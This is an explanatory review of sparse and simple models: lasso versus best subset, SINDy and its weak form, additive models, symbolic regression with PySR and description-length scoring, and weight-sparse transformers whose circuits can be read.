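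The difference matters most when there are more candidate inputs than measurements. Least squares then has infinitely many perfect fits, and Tibshirani and Wasserman point out that at least one input will have a positive weight in one of them and a negative weight in another. This makes the model impossible to interpret. The lasso may also have more than one solution in unusual cases, but its solutions never give the same input opposite signs.

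### How noise decides between the lasso and best subset

Many statisticians regarded the lasso as an easily computed but inferior substitute for best subset selection. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder seemed to confirm this in 2016, when they used modern optimisation software to solve best-subset problems with hundreds of inputs and found that best subset generally predicted better than the lasso. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, repeated the simulations with noisier data.

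Hastie and colleagues described the noise by the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the true relation divided by the variance of the noise. At a ratio of 1, even the perfect model explains only half of the variation in the outcome. The 2016 study had used ratios from about 2 to 10, which they considered too high because, in their experience, models of noisy observational data rarely explain half of the variation and more typically explain a fifth. They tried ten ratios from 0.05 to 6.

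The lasso predicted better than best subset when the signal-to-noise ratio was low, and worse when it was high. In one set of simulations, with 100 examples and 10 inputs, five of which mattered, best subset overtook the lasso at a ratio of about 1.2. With 500 examples and 100 inputs, it overtook the lasso at about 0.4. With 1,000 inputs and only 50 or 100 examples, it often never overtook the lasso.

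Bias and variance explain the pattern. Best subset either keeps an input or drops it entirely, so a small change in noisy data can swap one input for another and change the predictions abruptly. The lasso's predictions change gradually, which lowers their variance, but its shrinkage adds bias. When the data have little noise, there is little variance to reduce, so the added bias increases the error.

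When Hastie and colleagues tuned the lasso for the best predictions in these simulations, it kept far more inputs than best subset did. A penalty strong enough to remove the useless inputs also shrank the useful ones too much. The relaxed lasso fixes this by using least squares to refit the inputs that the lasso selects, then mixing the lasso and least-squares weights. In the example above, it could give the first input any weight between 2.5 and 3.0, chosen using held-out data. It performed as well as or better than the other methods in nearly all the simulations, and its models were as sparse as those of best subset except in the noisiest simulations.

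The comparison has some limits. Hastie and colleagues allowed the software three minutes for each subset size, which may have held best subset back on the largest problems. The true function was always a weighted sum of the candidate inputs, and the study scored the methods on their predictions, not on whether they found the right inputs. The differences in variance explained were also small in absolute terms. But the main result seems solid, and it is a reason not to treat the sparsest fit as the ideal that other methods approximate.

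### SINDy: a sparse equation for change over time

Sparse regression can also find differential equations, which give the rate at which a system changes from its present state. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, introduced the best-known method, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics). One of their tests was the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere:

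dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Its behaviour is chaotic, so two nearly identical starting points soon lead to very different paths. But its equations have only seven terms when multiplied out. SINDy recovers them as follows.

1. Measure the state. Brunton and colleagues simulated x, y and z from time 0 to time 100 in steps of 0.001, about 100,000 rows of data.
2. Estimate the derivatives dx/dt, dy/dt and dz/dt in every row. In practice this usually means comparing successive measurements. For this test the researchers added random noise to the derivatives.
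3. Build the candidate library. Here it had one column for every product of x, y and z up to the fifth degree, plus a constant, for a total of 56 columns.
4. Fit each derivative as a weighted sum of all the columns by least squares. This gives 168 weights, and normally none of them is exactly zero.
5. Set every weight smaller than a cutoff λ to zero.
6. Refit by least squares, using only the surviving columns, and repeat steps 5 and 6 until the set of survivors stops changing.

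With noise of variance 1 on the derivatives, the procedure kept the seven true terms and set the other 161 weights to zero. The estimated weights in the first equation were −9.9996 and 9.9998, where the true values are −10 and 10. In the second equation, the weight whose true value is 28 was estimated as 27.998.

In SINDy, λ is the minimum size for a weight, whereas in the lasso and best subset it sets the strength of a penalty. With orthonormal columns, deleting weights with absolute value below 1 gives the same answer as best subset with a penalty of 0.5 per nonzero weight. Real library columns overlap, so when SINDy deletes one, the remaining columns account for part of what it explained and their weights change. SINDy therefore refits after each round of deletions.

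A cutoff on size also makes the answer depend on the units. In the engineer's formula for stopping distance, v + v²/14 with v in metres per second, the weights are 1 and 0.071. With v in kilometres per hour, they are 0.278 and 0.0055. A cutoff of 0.05 would keep the braking term in metres per second but delete it in kilometres per hour. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (Li, Larrañaga and colleagues, 2026) recommends rescaling the columns to a common size when their magnitudes differ greatly. To choose λ, Brunton and colleagues suggest holding back some data and plotting accuracy against the number of terms. The curve often has an elbow, beyond which further terms add little accuracy.

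### Noisy derivatives and the weak form

The Lorenz test was easy because the noise was in the derivatives, not the states. Real instruments measure states with noise, and differentiating those measurements amplifies it. Li and colleagues show this with a wave-shaped error, whose derivative grows in proportion to its frequency. If a position sensor is off by up to 1 mm and the error oscillates 100 times a second, the estimated velocity is off by up to 0.63 m/s.

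In *AutoSINDy*, Basiri and Nicholson (2026) found that for a damped oscillator, noise equal to 1% of each variable's standard deviation produced a 45% error in the estimated derivatives. Noise of 5% produced a 224% error.

The weak form of SINDy, which Messenger and Bortz developed, avoids differentiating the data. Take one equation, dx/dt = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …, where the θs are library terms. Choose a smooth bump φ(t) that is zero outside a short stretch of time, multiply both sides by it, and integrate over time. Because the bump vanishes at both ends, integration by parts turns the left-hand side into

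∫ φ (dx/dt) dt = −∫ (dφ/dt) x dt

The derivative now applies to the bump, which the modeller chose and can differentiate exactly. The noisy x appears only inside an integral, where its errors partly cancel. Each position of the bump gives one row of an ordinary regression, and the deletion and refitting go on as before.

Basiri and Nicholson compared two versions of their method on six simulated systems, one using the weak form and the other using estimated derivatives. Both versions had identical libraries. A trial counted as a success if the model explained over 99% of the variation in the derivatives along a noise-free path from a new starting point. At 5% noise, the weak form succeeded in 91.7% of trials and the version with estimated derivatives in 83.3%. At 20% noise, the weak form succeeded in 67.5% and the other version in 0%.

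With a large generic library, the weak form succeeded in 25.9% of trials across all noise levels, compared with 45.0% for ordinary SINDy with the same library. It outperformed ordinary SINDy only when the noise reached 10%. So the weak form helps with noise but does not make up for a poor library.

### Similar columns and missing terms

If a library is too large, some of its terms may be strongly correlated. For speeds spread evenly between 30 and 80 km/h, speed and its square have a correlation of 0.993. Least squares can then raise one weight and lower the other with almost no change in fit, so small errors in the data cause large changes in the weights. A term that doesn't belong may get a large weight and survive the cutoff.

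Brunton and colleagues encountered this with a simple linear system of three variables. SINDy found the right equations with a library of second- or third-degree terms, but failed when they added fourth- and fifth-degree terms. The variables decayed exponentially, and so did their products, so combinations of products could imitate the true terms. In the tests by Basiri and Nicholson, the generic library contained polynomials, sines, cosines and their products. The equations for the Van der Pol oscillator take 6 arithmetic operations to write, but ordinary SINDy with this library typically returned equations with 274 operations.

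Basiri and Nicholson address this by pruning the library before the regression. Their program sorts the candidate terms from simplest to most complex and admits each one only if its correlation with every term already admitted is below a limit, so the library itself favours simple terms. Pruning can also remove terms that belong in the true formula. With a limit of 0.99, the program would admit the engineer's speed column and reject its square, though the formula needs both. Data from a wider range of speeds would help her more, because the correlation between the two columns would fall to 0.97 if she measured from 0 to 130 km/h.

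An extension called Ensemble-SINDy can reveal the problem by fitting many models to random resamples of the data and recording how often each term appears. Terms that appear in only some of the models are suspect.

A library can also lack a term in the true equation, such as a sine, and then no cutoff can recover the equation. AutoSINDy, built by Basiri and Nicholson, looks for the missing terms with symbolic regression, using the program PySR. It runs PySR on three random samples of 400 points, breaks the resulting formulas into terms, prunes them, and passes the remaining terms to the weak form of SINDy.

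AutoSINDy succeeded in 89.7% of 960 trials, while PySR alone succeeded in 22.3%. On the damped pendulum, whose equation contains the sine of the angle, AutoSINDy succeeded in 90.0% of trials and ordinary SINDy in 30.6%, even though the generic library included sines.

Basiri and Nicholson are only partly right that the method needs no prior knowledge of the mathematical form, because they gave PySR a list of operations (addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine, cosine, square and cube). All six test systems can be written with that list, but a model of a system that involved division or a square root would still be missing a term. Models that predicted well did not always have the right equation. On a score that equals 1 only when a model has exactly the true terms, AutoSINDy averaged 0.87 without noise and 0.59 at 20% noise.

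### The wrong coordinates

An equation may be sparse in one set of variables and not in another. Li and colleagues give the example of a pendulum filmed on video, where software records the weight's horizontal and vertical positions, x and y. For a pendulum of length 1, the law of motion in terms of the angle θ has one term, −g sin θ, where g is the strength of gravity. In terms of x and y, the two accelerations together need six terms, such as xy and x multiplied by the square of a velocity. Because x² + y² is always 1, many library columns are exact copies of one another. Li and colleagues advise converting to the natural variables first whenever they are known.

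When suitable coordinates are not known, a learner can look for them. With polynomials up to the fifth degree, the number of library columns grows from 56 for three variables to 3,003 for ten, so any large system needs compressing first. For a simulated fluid flowing past a cylinder, Brunton and colleagues used a standard linear method to reduce each snapshot of the flow from 292,500 numbers to three coordinates. SINDy then found equations with quadratic terms that agreed with a model fluid dynamicists had taken decades to reach.

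This worked only because the data included the period before the flow settled into its regular pattern. In the settled flow, the third coordinate z is very nearly x² + y², so a term xz is indistinguishable from x(x² + y²). When the researchers left out the unsettled data, SINDy returned a cubic model in x and y alone. That model has fewer variables and fits the settled flow, but it is wrong elsewhere.

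In 2019, Champion, Lusch, Kutz and Brunton combined SINDy with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. They trained the network and the sparse equation together, minimising the sum of the reconstruction error, the equation's error in predicting how the compressed numbers change, and a lasso penalty on the equation's weights. This pushes the network towards compressed numbers whose changes a short equation can describe.

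Noise harms this method too, since it also needs derivatives. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (Ding, 2026) adds another network that estimates the measurement errors along with the dynamics. The cleaned data then go to the autoencoder. On the Lorenz system, the method recovered a readable equation and an accurate estimate of the noise, but one well-known test system is limited evidence. The equation can also be hard to interpret despite being short, because a neural network defines its variables, and they need not correspond to anything a person could name.

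### Is parsimony the best regulariser for physics?

A regulariser is anything that helps prevent a model from overfitting. Kutz and Brunton (2022), in *Parsimony as the ultimate regularizer for physics-informed machine learning*, argue that parsimony is the best regulariser for physical systems. They propose applying it to the number of coordinates, the terms of the governing equations, and the way those equations depend on parameters such as flow speed. They claim that the resulting models are more physical, meaning that they generalise and take the form of governing equations.

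Slides for a 2021 talk, *Deep learning for the Discovery of Parsimonious Physics Models*, support the claim by comparing Kepler with Newton, a comparison Brunton and colleagues had explained in their SINDy paper. Kepler fitted ellipses to the paths of the planets, whereas Newton found the law that produces the ellipses. Only Newton's law predicts what happens to a body pushed off its path, and engineers could use it to land a spacecraft on the moon.

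The comparison is a good argument for modelling rates of change, as SINDy does, but a weaker one for parsimony, because an ellipse is also a very simple description. Kepler's and Newton's formulas differed less in length than in what they described.

The claim also depends on Brunton and colleagues' stated assumption that only a few terms in the library matter. They say this holds for many physical systems, which seems right for the textbook systems in their tests. But researchers choose those systems partly because their equations are short, so success on them is weak evidence of how often a few terms from a library chosen in advance are enough to describe a natural system.

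*On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) defines an interpretable model as one whose mechanism people understand, and argues that sparsity is often unnecessary for this. It also doubts that interpretable discovery is possible without prior knowledge. An example in the tutorial by Li and colleagues is consistent with that doubt. The full equations of a four-rotor drone are too complicated for standard SINDy to find easily, so the tutorial fixes the parts that follow from the known mechanics of rigid bodies and uses SINDy to find only the unknown forces and moments.

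### Additive models: one curve per input

A sparse model needs a list of terms in advance. An additive model avoids the list by letting the data draw a curve for each input. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed the general theory in the 1980s. The prediction is

a + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

where a is a constant and each f is a smooth curve. For stopping distance, one curve might show the effect of speed, another that of the car's load and a third that of tyre age. A reader can plot each curve and see what the model does with that input.

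Without a penalty, each curve could bend to pass through the noise. The usual method adds a roughness penalty for each curve to the sum of squared errors:

λⱼ ∫ fⱼ″(t)² dt

The second derivative f″ measures how sharply the curve bends. A straight line has no roughness, and doubling the number of wiggles in a wave of fixed height multiplies its roughness by 16. If λⱼ is very large, the curve becomes a straight line, and if this happens for every input, the model becomes an ordinary linear one. If λⱼ is zero, the curve can follow every bump in the data. Cross-validation or a similar rule normally sets a separate λⱼ for each input.

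The penalty also applies to real curvature. The braking curve v²/14 bends at every speed, and its roughness over the engineer's range is about 0.28. With few measurements and a high λ, the fitted curve will be too straight. The penalty favours constrained models rather than models with few components. This differs from SINDy, which penalises a quadratic term no more than a linear one.

The classic way to fit the curves is backfitting. The learner starts with every curve flat. For each input in turn, it subtracts the current predictions of all the other curves from the outcome and fits a smooth curve for that input to what is left. It repeats this cycle until the curves stop changing. It also shifts each curve to average zero, because otherwise it could raise one curve and lower another by the same amount without changing any prediction.

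Modern software often writes each curve as a weighted sum of many small, fixed bumps. The roughness penalty then becomes a version of the ridge penalty, and the whole model can be fitted in one step. Like ridge, this penalty doesn't produce exact zeros. It may turn a curve into a straight line, but it doesn't remove it. To remove inputs entirely, the modeller can add a lasso-like penalty on the size of each curve, which can set all of that curve's weights to zero together.

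The explainable boosting machine, a widely used program from Microsoft researchers, builds each curve from thousands of tiny decision trees that use only that curve's input. It cycles through the inputs, adds a small correction to each curve in turn, and stops when the error on held-out data no longer falls. The small corrections and early stopping take the place of a roughness penalty. The resulting curves are made of many fine steps, so they can show sudden jumps that a smooth curve would blur. In benchmarks on tabular data, such models are often nearly as accurate as much less constrained ones.

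Additive models go wrong when the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose a car brakes at 7 m/s² on a dry road and 3.5 m/s² on a wet one. The wet road adds 7.1 m to the stopping distance at 10 m/s and 28.6 m at 20 m/s. An additive model must add the same distance for the wet road at both speeds. Even the best additive fit to these four cases is off by 5.4 m on each, and more data would not reduce this error.

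The remedy is to add a surface for a pair of inputs, such as speed and road condition, which a reader can view as a coloured map. With 30 inputs there are 435 possible pairs, which is too many maps to read. In 2013, Lou, Caruana and colleagues proposed fitting the single curves first, ranking the pairs by how much each would reduce the remaining error, and keeping only the best few. A map can also absorb part of the single curves for its two inputs, so well-designed software moves any effect that depends on one input alone back into that input's curve. Otherwise the speed curve could look nearly flat, and the engineer could wrongly conclude that speed hardly matters.

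## How does a learner search for a short formula?

Symbolic regression needs only a list of operations, such as addition, multiplication and the exponential, whereas SINDy needs a list of terms. A program searches the formulas those operations can form. It has to find a formula that fits, and then decide how much extra length a better fit is worth.

### A formula as a tree

If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the car brakes at 7 m/s², the stopping distance in metres is v × (1.5 + 0.071 × v), where v is the speed in metres per second. A program stores this formula as a tree. The outer multiplication is at the top, with one branch ending in v and the other leading to an addition, which joins 1.5 to the multiplication of 0.071 and v. Each operation, constant and appearance of a variable is one node, so the tree has seven nodes.

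PySR, the program that supplied missing terms to AutoSINDy, measures complexity by this node count by default. According to PySR's *Features and Options*, a user can assign a different complexity to each operation, cap the total size, or restrict what an operation may contain, such as by allowing only a single constant or variable as an exponent. Miles Cranmer argues in his 2023 paper on the program, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, that the best measure of simplicity is whatever the user finds easiest to interpret. For example, a dilogarithm may be an everyday sight to a particle physicist but very odd to a specialist in fluids.

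Even a small vocabulary gives an enormous number of formulas. With the four arithmetic operations, one variable and a symbol for constants, there are 5,120 ways to write a formula with seven nodes, about 1.8 billion with 15 and about 36 trillion with 21. Many of these are duplicates, but the learner still has to find values for the constants in each distinct formula.

### Mutation, crossover and constants

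Most programs therefore sample the space by imitating evolution. PySR works roughly as follows.

1. Create several separate populations of random three-node formulas.
2. Draw 12 formulas at random from a population and, nine times out of ten, take the best of them as the parent. Otherwise drop the best one and repeat the choice among the rest.
3. Copy the parent and mutate the copy. A mutation may change a constant, swap one operation for another, insert a node, or cut off a branch. About once in a hundred steps, PySR instead takes two parents and exchanges branches between them, which is called crossover.
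4. Put the new formula in the place of the oldest one in the population.
5. After many such steps, simplify the formulas algebraically and fit their constants with a standard optimiser.
6. Record the most accurate formula found so far at each length, copy some formulas from one population to another, and return to step 2.

Step 4 removes the oldest formula rather than the worst so that one early success can't take over the population. For a similar reason, PySR sometimes keeps a mutation that worsens the fit, though less often as a round goes on.

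Fitting the constants matters because a formula with the right structure can predict very badly if its constants are wrong. If the constant 0.071 in the driver's formula were 1, the typical error at speeds between 30 and 80 km/h would be about 260 m, far larger than the error from predicting the same distance at every speed.

Simplifying too often would also do harm. Suppose the population contains v × 2.7. A mutation might turn it into v × (1.5 + 1.2), a longer version of the same formula. If another mutation then multiplies the 1.2 by v, the learner only needs to refit the constants to reach the true formula. Simplifying immediately after the first mutation would have blocked this route by turning the formula back into v × 2.7.

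During the search, PySR penalises length and also increases the error it assigns to formulas whose length is already common in the population. This keeps a mix of short and long formulas in the population. The preference for short formulas comes mainly from the size limit and the final choice of formula.

### Choosing from the front

The search returns a list of the most accurate formula at each length, called the Pareto front. Suppose the engineer measures the slow driver at speeds spread evenly between 30 and 80 km/h, her measurements scatter by about 3 m, and she limits formulas to seven nodes. With plenty of data, the front looks like this, with noise contributing 9.0 to every error.

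| Formula | Nodes | Mean squared error (m²) | PySR's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40.7 | 1 | 228.1 | none |
| 2.73 × v | 3 | 25.6 | 1.09 |
| 3.68 × (v − 4.22) | 5 | 10.1 | 0.47 |
| v × (1.5 + 0.071 × v) | 7 | 9.0 | 0.06 |

With a complexity penalty of λ per node, the engineer gets the true formula if λ is below 0.53, the straight line if it is between 0.53 and 7.8, the formula proportional to speed if it is between 7.8 and 101, and the constant if it is above 101.

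PySR's default rule does not use a fixed λ. A formula's score is the fall in the natural logarithm of the error from the previous formula on the front, divided by the number of nodes added. PySR discards every formula whose error is more than 1.5 times the lowest on the front and picks the highest score among the rest. Here the cut-off is 13.5, which leaves the last two formulas, and the straight line has the higher score. At 130 km/h, the line predicts 117 m, but the true distance is 147 m.

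A million more measurements wouldn't change this choice, because the rule uses only average errors. If the measurements were precise enough to bring the scatter below about 1.45 m, the line's error would exceed the cut-off and PySR would choose the true formula. PySR reports the whole front, so the engineer can choose another formula from it, but she needs a reason beyond the default rule.

### Fit and length in the same unit

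Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, objects that a front provides no exchange rate between accuracy and length. A different definition of length can also change which formulas are on it. His remedy, which he developed with Deaglan Bartlett and Pedro Ferreira, applies minimum description length to whole formulas. The score to minimise is

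−ln P + k ln n + Σ ( ½ ln I + ln |θ| − ½ ln 3 )

where P is the probability of the measurements under the fitted formula, k is the number of nodes, and n is the number of different symbols in the tree. The sum runs over the fitted constants θ. I measures how sharply the fit worsens when a constant moves, so a constant that the data determine precisely needs more digits and costs more. (The full score also charges for any whole numbers that appear during simplification.) The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

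The engineer can apply this to the last two formulas on her front, assuming that she knows the 3 m scatter. Both are built from four symbols: plus, times, the speed and a constant. The true formula has two more nodes than the straight line, which add 2 ln 4, or 2.8 nats, to its description length, but its constants happen to take 0.4 nats less to encode. Its better fit saves 0.059 nats per measurement on average, so its total becomes shorter than the line's at about 41 measurements. At 400 it is 21 nats shorter, which gives odds of more than a billion to one in its favour, though PySR's default would still choose the line.

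Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, start from probability theory instead. They ask how plausible each formula is given the data. After a standard approximation, the most plausible formula is the one that minimises

−ln P + ½(c + 1) ln N − ln p

for c constants and N measurements, where p is the formula's prior probability. They base the prior on how often each operation occurs in a collection of existing formulas, so common operations are cheap and rare ones are expensive. For the engineer, both formulas have two constants and they differ only in one extra multiplication. The true formula wins once its better fit outweighs the price of that multiplication.

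Desmond shows that his score closely approximates the Bayesian one with a prior that penalises each node by ln n. Unlike a penalty on plain length, neither method requires the modeller to pick λ, though she still chooses the operations and the prior.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo compared their Bayesian program with PySR on default settings, using data from a straight line and from a constant, with 10, 100 and 1,000 points and four levels of noise. For the straight line, PySR found the right formula when there was little noise, but overfitted badly when there was a lot. The Bayesian program sometimes returned too simple a formula at high noise, but this hardly affected its predictions. When the truth was the constant 31, the Bayesian program found it every time and PySR never did. PySR's rule rewards a formula for improving on its predecessor on the front, and a constant has no predecessor because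 it is the shortest possible formula. These are very easy problems, and a user who looked at the front might have picked the constant. Still, finding a relationship in pure noise is a real defect in a default rule.

A better rule can't make up for weak data. Desmond applied his method to 32 measurements of how fast the universe has expanded at different times. It scored a five-node formula 7.1 nats better than the simplest form of the Friedmann equation, which is standard in cosmology. That corresponds to odds of about 1,240 to one. The shorter formula scores better because the two curves are nearly the same over the range of the data, so he doesn't conclude that the Friedmann equation is wrong. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo describe a stricter limit. For a given amount of data, there is a noise level above which no algorithm can identify the true formula from the data alone.

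The shortest description is also not always sensible. For the energy field thought to have driven the universe's early expansion, Desmond's method returned exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which has only six nodes but is unlikely to follow from any reasonable physical theory. With a prior learned from published theories, which favours familiar combinations of operations, it instead returned formulas such as θ₀(θ₁ + (ln φ)²). This is a good reason to use knowledge of the subject in the prior, but doing so also makes a physicist less likely to find something unfamiliar.

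### Searching everything

A good selection rule doesn't help if the search never reaches the right formula, and an evolutionary search isn't guaranteed to reach it. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira's program, Exhaustive Symbolic Regression, instead generates every formula up to a size limit, merges the duplicates and fits the constants in those that remain.

Desmond reports a test on 100,000 noise-free points from the bell curve of the normal distribution. The exhaustive program found a seven-node version of the formula. Of the five other programs, only Operon found the formula, in an 11-node version, while PySR and the others returned approximations. The test is weak evidence of how the programs compare in general, because it used one problem and a short answer favours exhaustive search. But it does show that a widely used program can miss a seven-node formula.

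This guarantee requires an exhaustive search, which takes about 200 hours of processor time for formulas of up to ten nodes. The time grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Desmond suggests using exhaustive search for short formulas and evolutionary search for longer ones.

### How often does the search recover a known equation?

The standard test is to generate data from a known equation and see whether the program returns it. In 2021, La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues introduced SRBench in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*. It compared 14 symbolic regression methods and 7 other machine learning methods on 252 problems, 130 of which had known equations. They counted a formula as a solution if it wasn't a constant and differed from the true one only by an added or multiplied constant. They found that several approaches recovered exact equations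 about equally well when the data were noisy.

Cranmer thought such problems were too artificial, so he assembled nine laws that scientists first found by fitting data, using the original measurements where he could. He gave six programs five attempts at each law and checked by eye whether the true formula appeared anywhere on the front. PySR found seven of the laws on every attempt but never found Planck's law of radiation or the Rydberg formula for spectral lines. It succeeded in 35 of 45 attempts, compared with 22 for DSR, which trains a neural network to propose formulas, and 9 for Operon. An equation-learning network and a transformer trained in advance on synthetic formulas found none of the laws. Cranmer wrote PySR and acknowledges that he was more likely to run it in a stable setting than the other programs. Of DSR's 23 failures, 17 produced no usable formula.

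*Call for Action* (Imai Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from a new edition of SRBench. The researchers ran 25 methods 30 times on each of 24 datasets. Twelve of the datasets came from physical laws or empirical relations, including all nine of Cranmer's. No method was best on every dataset. Only one program retrieved one of the laws, Leavitt's relation between the brightness of a pulsating star and its period.

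For Kepler's third law, with data on six planets, the nearest result on a scale combining length and accuracy was 1.98 × tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78. It fitted the data almost perfectly, but tanh levels off as the distance a grows, while the planets' periods keep lengthening.

The two tests give different results partly because they differ in design. The 2025 benchmark rescaled all variables to a common range before the search, which turns a pure power law into one with extra constants. It also reported the formulas closest to the known one in length and accuracy, whereas Cranmer looked for the right form along the whole front. The choice of test seems to affect the results at least as much as the choice of program.

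The most recent comparison, *SymbolicArena* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ran 15 methods three times on each of 50 problems, with three hours per run. A formula scored 1 if the language model Claude Opus 5 judged it equivalent to the true one, and at most 0.5 if it only partly resembled it. The table gives the average scores for training data with no noise, and with noise of 1% or 5% of the outcome's standard deviation.

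| Method | No noise | 1% noise | 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FePySR (PySR with a neural network to suggest features) | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| PySR | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| DSO (a version of DSR) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| iMCTS (a tree search) | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Because wrong formulas also earn points, these scores are only upper limits on the recovery rates. Without noise, even the best method recovered at most 48% of the equations. Accurate prediction was a weak guide to recovery. iMCTS predicted best both inside and outside the training range, but DSO had the highest resemblance score at both noise levels, despite much less accurate predictions.

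The scoring was strict. On one problem, PySR returned the true formula, sin x₁ + sin x₂², plus a constant of about 0.00000001, and scored 0.49. Under the 2021 definition, its formula would have counted as a solution.

### Formulas proposed by language models

A language model can propose new formulas in place of mutation. In LLM-SR, one of the methods in SymbolicArena, the model reads a prompt with up to two good earlier formulas, written as code, and proposes four new structures. An ordinary optimiser fits the constants, and the best candidates go into the pool for later prompts. A second method, DrSR, also gives the model notes on which changes helped and an analysis of the remaining errors.

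Without noise, LLM-SR scored 0.36 and DrSR 0.40 for resemblance to the true formula, below PySR's 0.45. With 5% noise they scored 0.31 and 0.33, about level with PySR. Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so their results are weak evidence of what the much stronger models of 2026 could do.

The test can also reward recall, because many benchmark equations come from physics textbooks, which are part of the text that language models learn from. A model asked for the force between two masses at a given distance can write down Newton's law without looking at the data. The researchers replaced variable names with labels such as x₀, which removes one clue. Some of their problems come from LLM-SRBench, a collection that Shojaee and colleagues designed in 2025 to make recall harder. One of the 50 problems adds the familiar logistic law of population growth to two other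 growth terms, one of them containing an exponential. A model might remember each part, but it would need the data to find the combination. An average score over textbook and invented equations can't show how much of the score comes from recall.

Recall can also be useful outside a benchmark. Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in their *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, hope that language models will draw on the scientific literature to suggest variables and functional forms. Those suggestions would serve much the same purpose as the priors that Guimerà and Sales-Pardo take from existing formulas. But the penalty their prior puts on a sine is easy to look up, while it is hard to tell which forms a language model favours or which equations it has already seen. The best check on a newly proposed law is data that did not exist when the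 model was trained.

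## Can neural networks be trained to be simple enough to read?

Short formulas suit problems with a few measured quantities, but nobody expects one to predict the next word of a text. The networks that do this have up to trillions of weights. Researchers who want to read such a network can analyse it after training or constrain it during training.

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithms a network uses, has mostly studied networks that are already trained. Researchers at Anthropic (2023) found that the neuron, a hidden unit that outputs a single number, is a poor unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to spread each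 concept over several neurons. Many researchers therefore train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the network's activity as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. Any explanation may then reflect the second model as well as the network.

### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built the constraint into training. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next token (a word or fragment of text) in Python code.

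After every training step, the training program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. This puts a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights instead of adding a penalty for them. Training starts with dense matrices, and the share of weights the program keeps shrinks over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. SINDy also deletes small weights and refits the others, but here a deleted weight can return, because the optimiser still computes an update for it at every step.

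With so few connections, each neuron can read from only a few of the channels that carry information between layers, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many channels. The researchers also allow only one activation in four to be nonzero in most parts of the network. The one exception to sparsity is a dense table that scores each possible next token based on the current one. The table has a great many entries, but each one is easy to interpret.

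### Finding the circuit for a task

A circuit is the part of a network that performs a given task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They call each neuron or channel a node, and each nonzero weight between two nodes an edge.

To isolate a circuit, the researchers attach an on-off switch to every node in the trained network. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training text. They train the switches to minimise the error on the task plus a penalty for each node left on, which acts as a complexity penalty. The circuit normally has to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

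The researchers compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted code about equally well. At any given loss on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Their procedure removes nodes, not individual edges, so the size of a dense circuit includes every weight between surviving nodes, even weights that hardly matter. This may account for part of the gap. When the researchers switched off only a circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network running, performance on the task fell sharply, so the network does depend on those nodes.

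The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows.

1. At the opening quotation mark, two neurons respond. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head collects information from earlier tokens. Each token has a key, which determines how much weight it gets, and a value, which is the number the head collects. This head takes its key from the first neuron and its value from the second, so it finds the opening mark and collects its type.
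3. At the end of the string, a positive number makes a double mark more likely and a negative number makes a single mark more likely.

The four main components of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think that someone could have worked out this circuit without knowing the task in advance. They doubt this for the other two circuits they traced by hand, although they had picked all three because they looked simple.

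### A failure predicted from the circuit

One of those other circuits determines whether to close a list with one square bracket or two. A detector is active at every opening bracket. One attention head averages the detector's activation over all the tokens so far, and another compares the average with a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15. In 10 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2 and a flat list with one has an average of 0.1, so the model closes both correctly. If the nested list is 20 tokens long, its average falls to 0.1, so the model should close it as if it were flat. A stray opening bracket in a comment before a flat list should raise the average to 0.2 and make the model produce two closing brackets.

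Gao and colleagues observed both errors in the sparse model. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. So sparsity did not make the model generalise better to longer lists, but it did let the researchers predict how it would fail. Otherwise they compared models by their error on ordinary Python code, which doesn't show whether sparse networks predict better in unfamiliar conditions.

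### The cost of sparse weights

In a network of fixed total size, having fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, partly because there are more places to put them. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights was still unsolved. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the same two obstacles.

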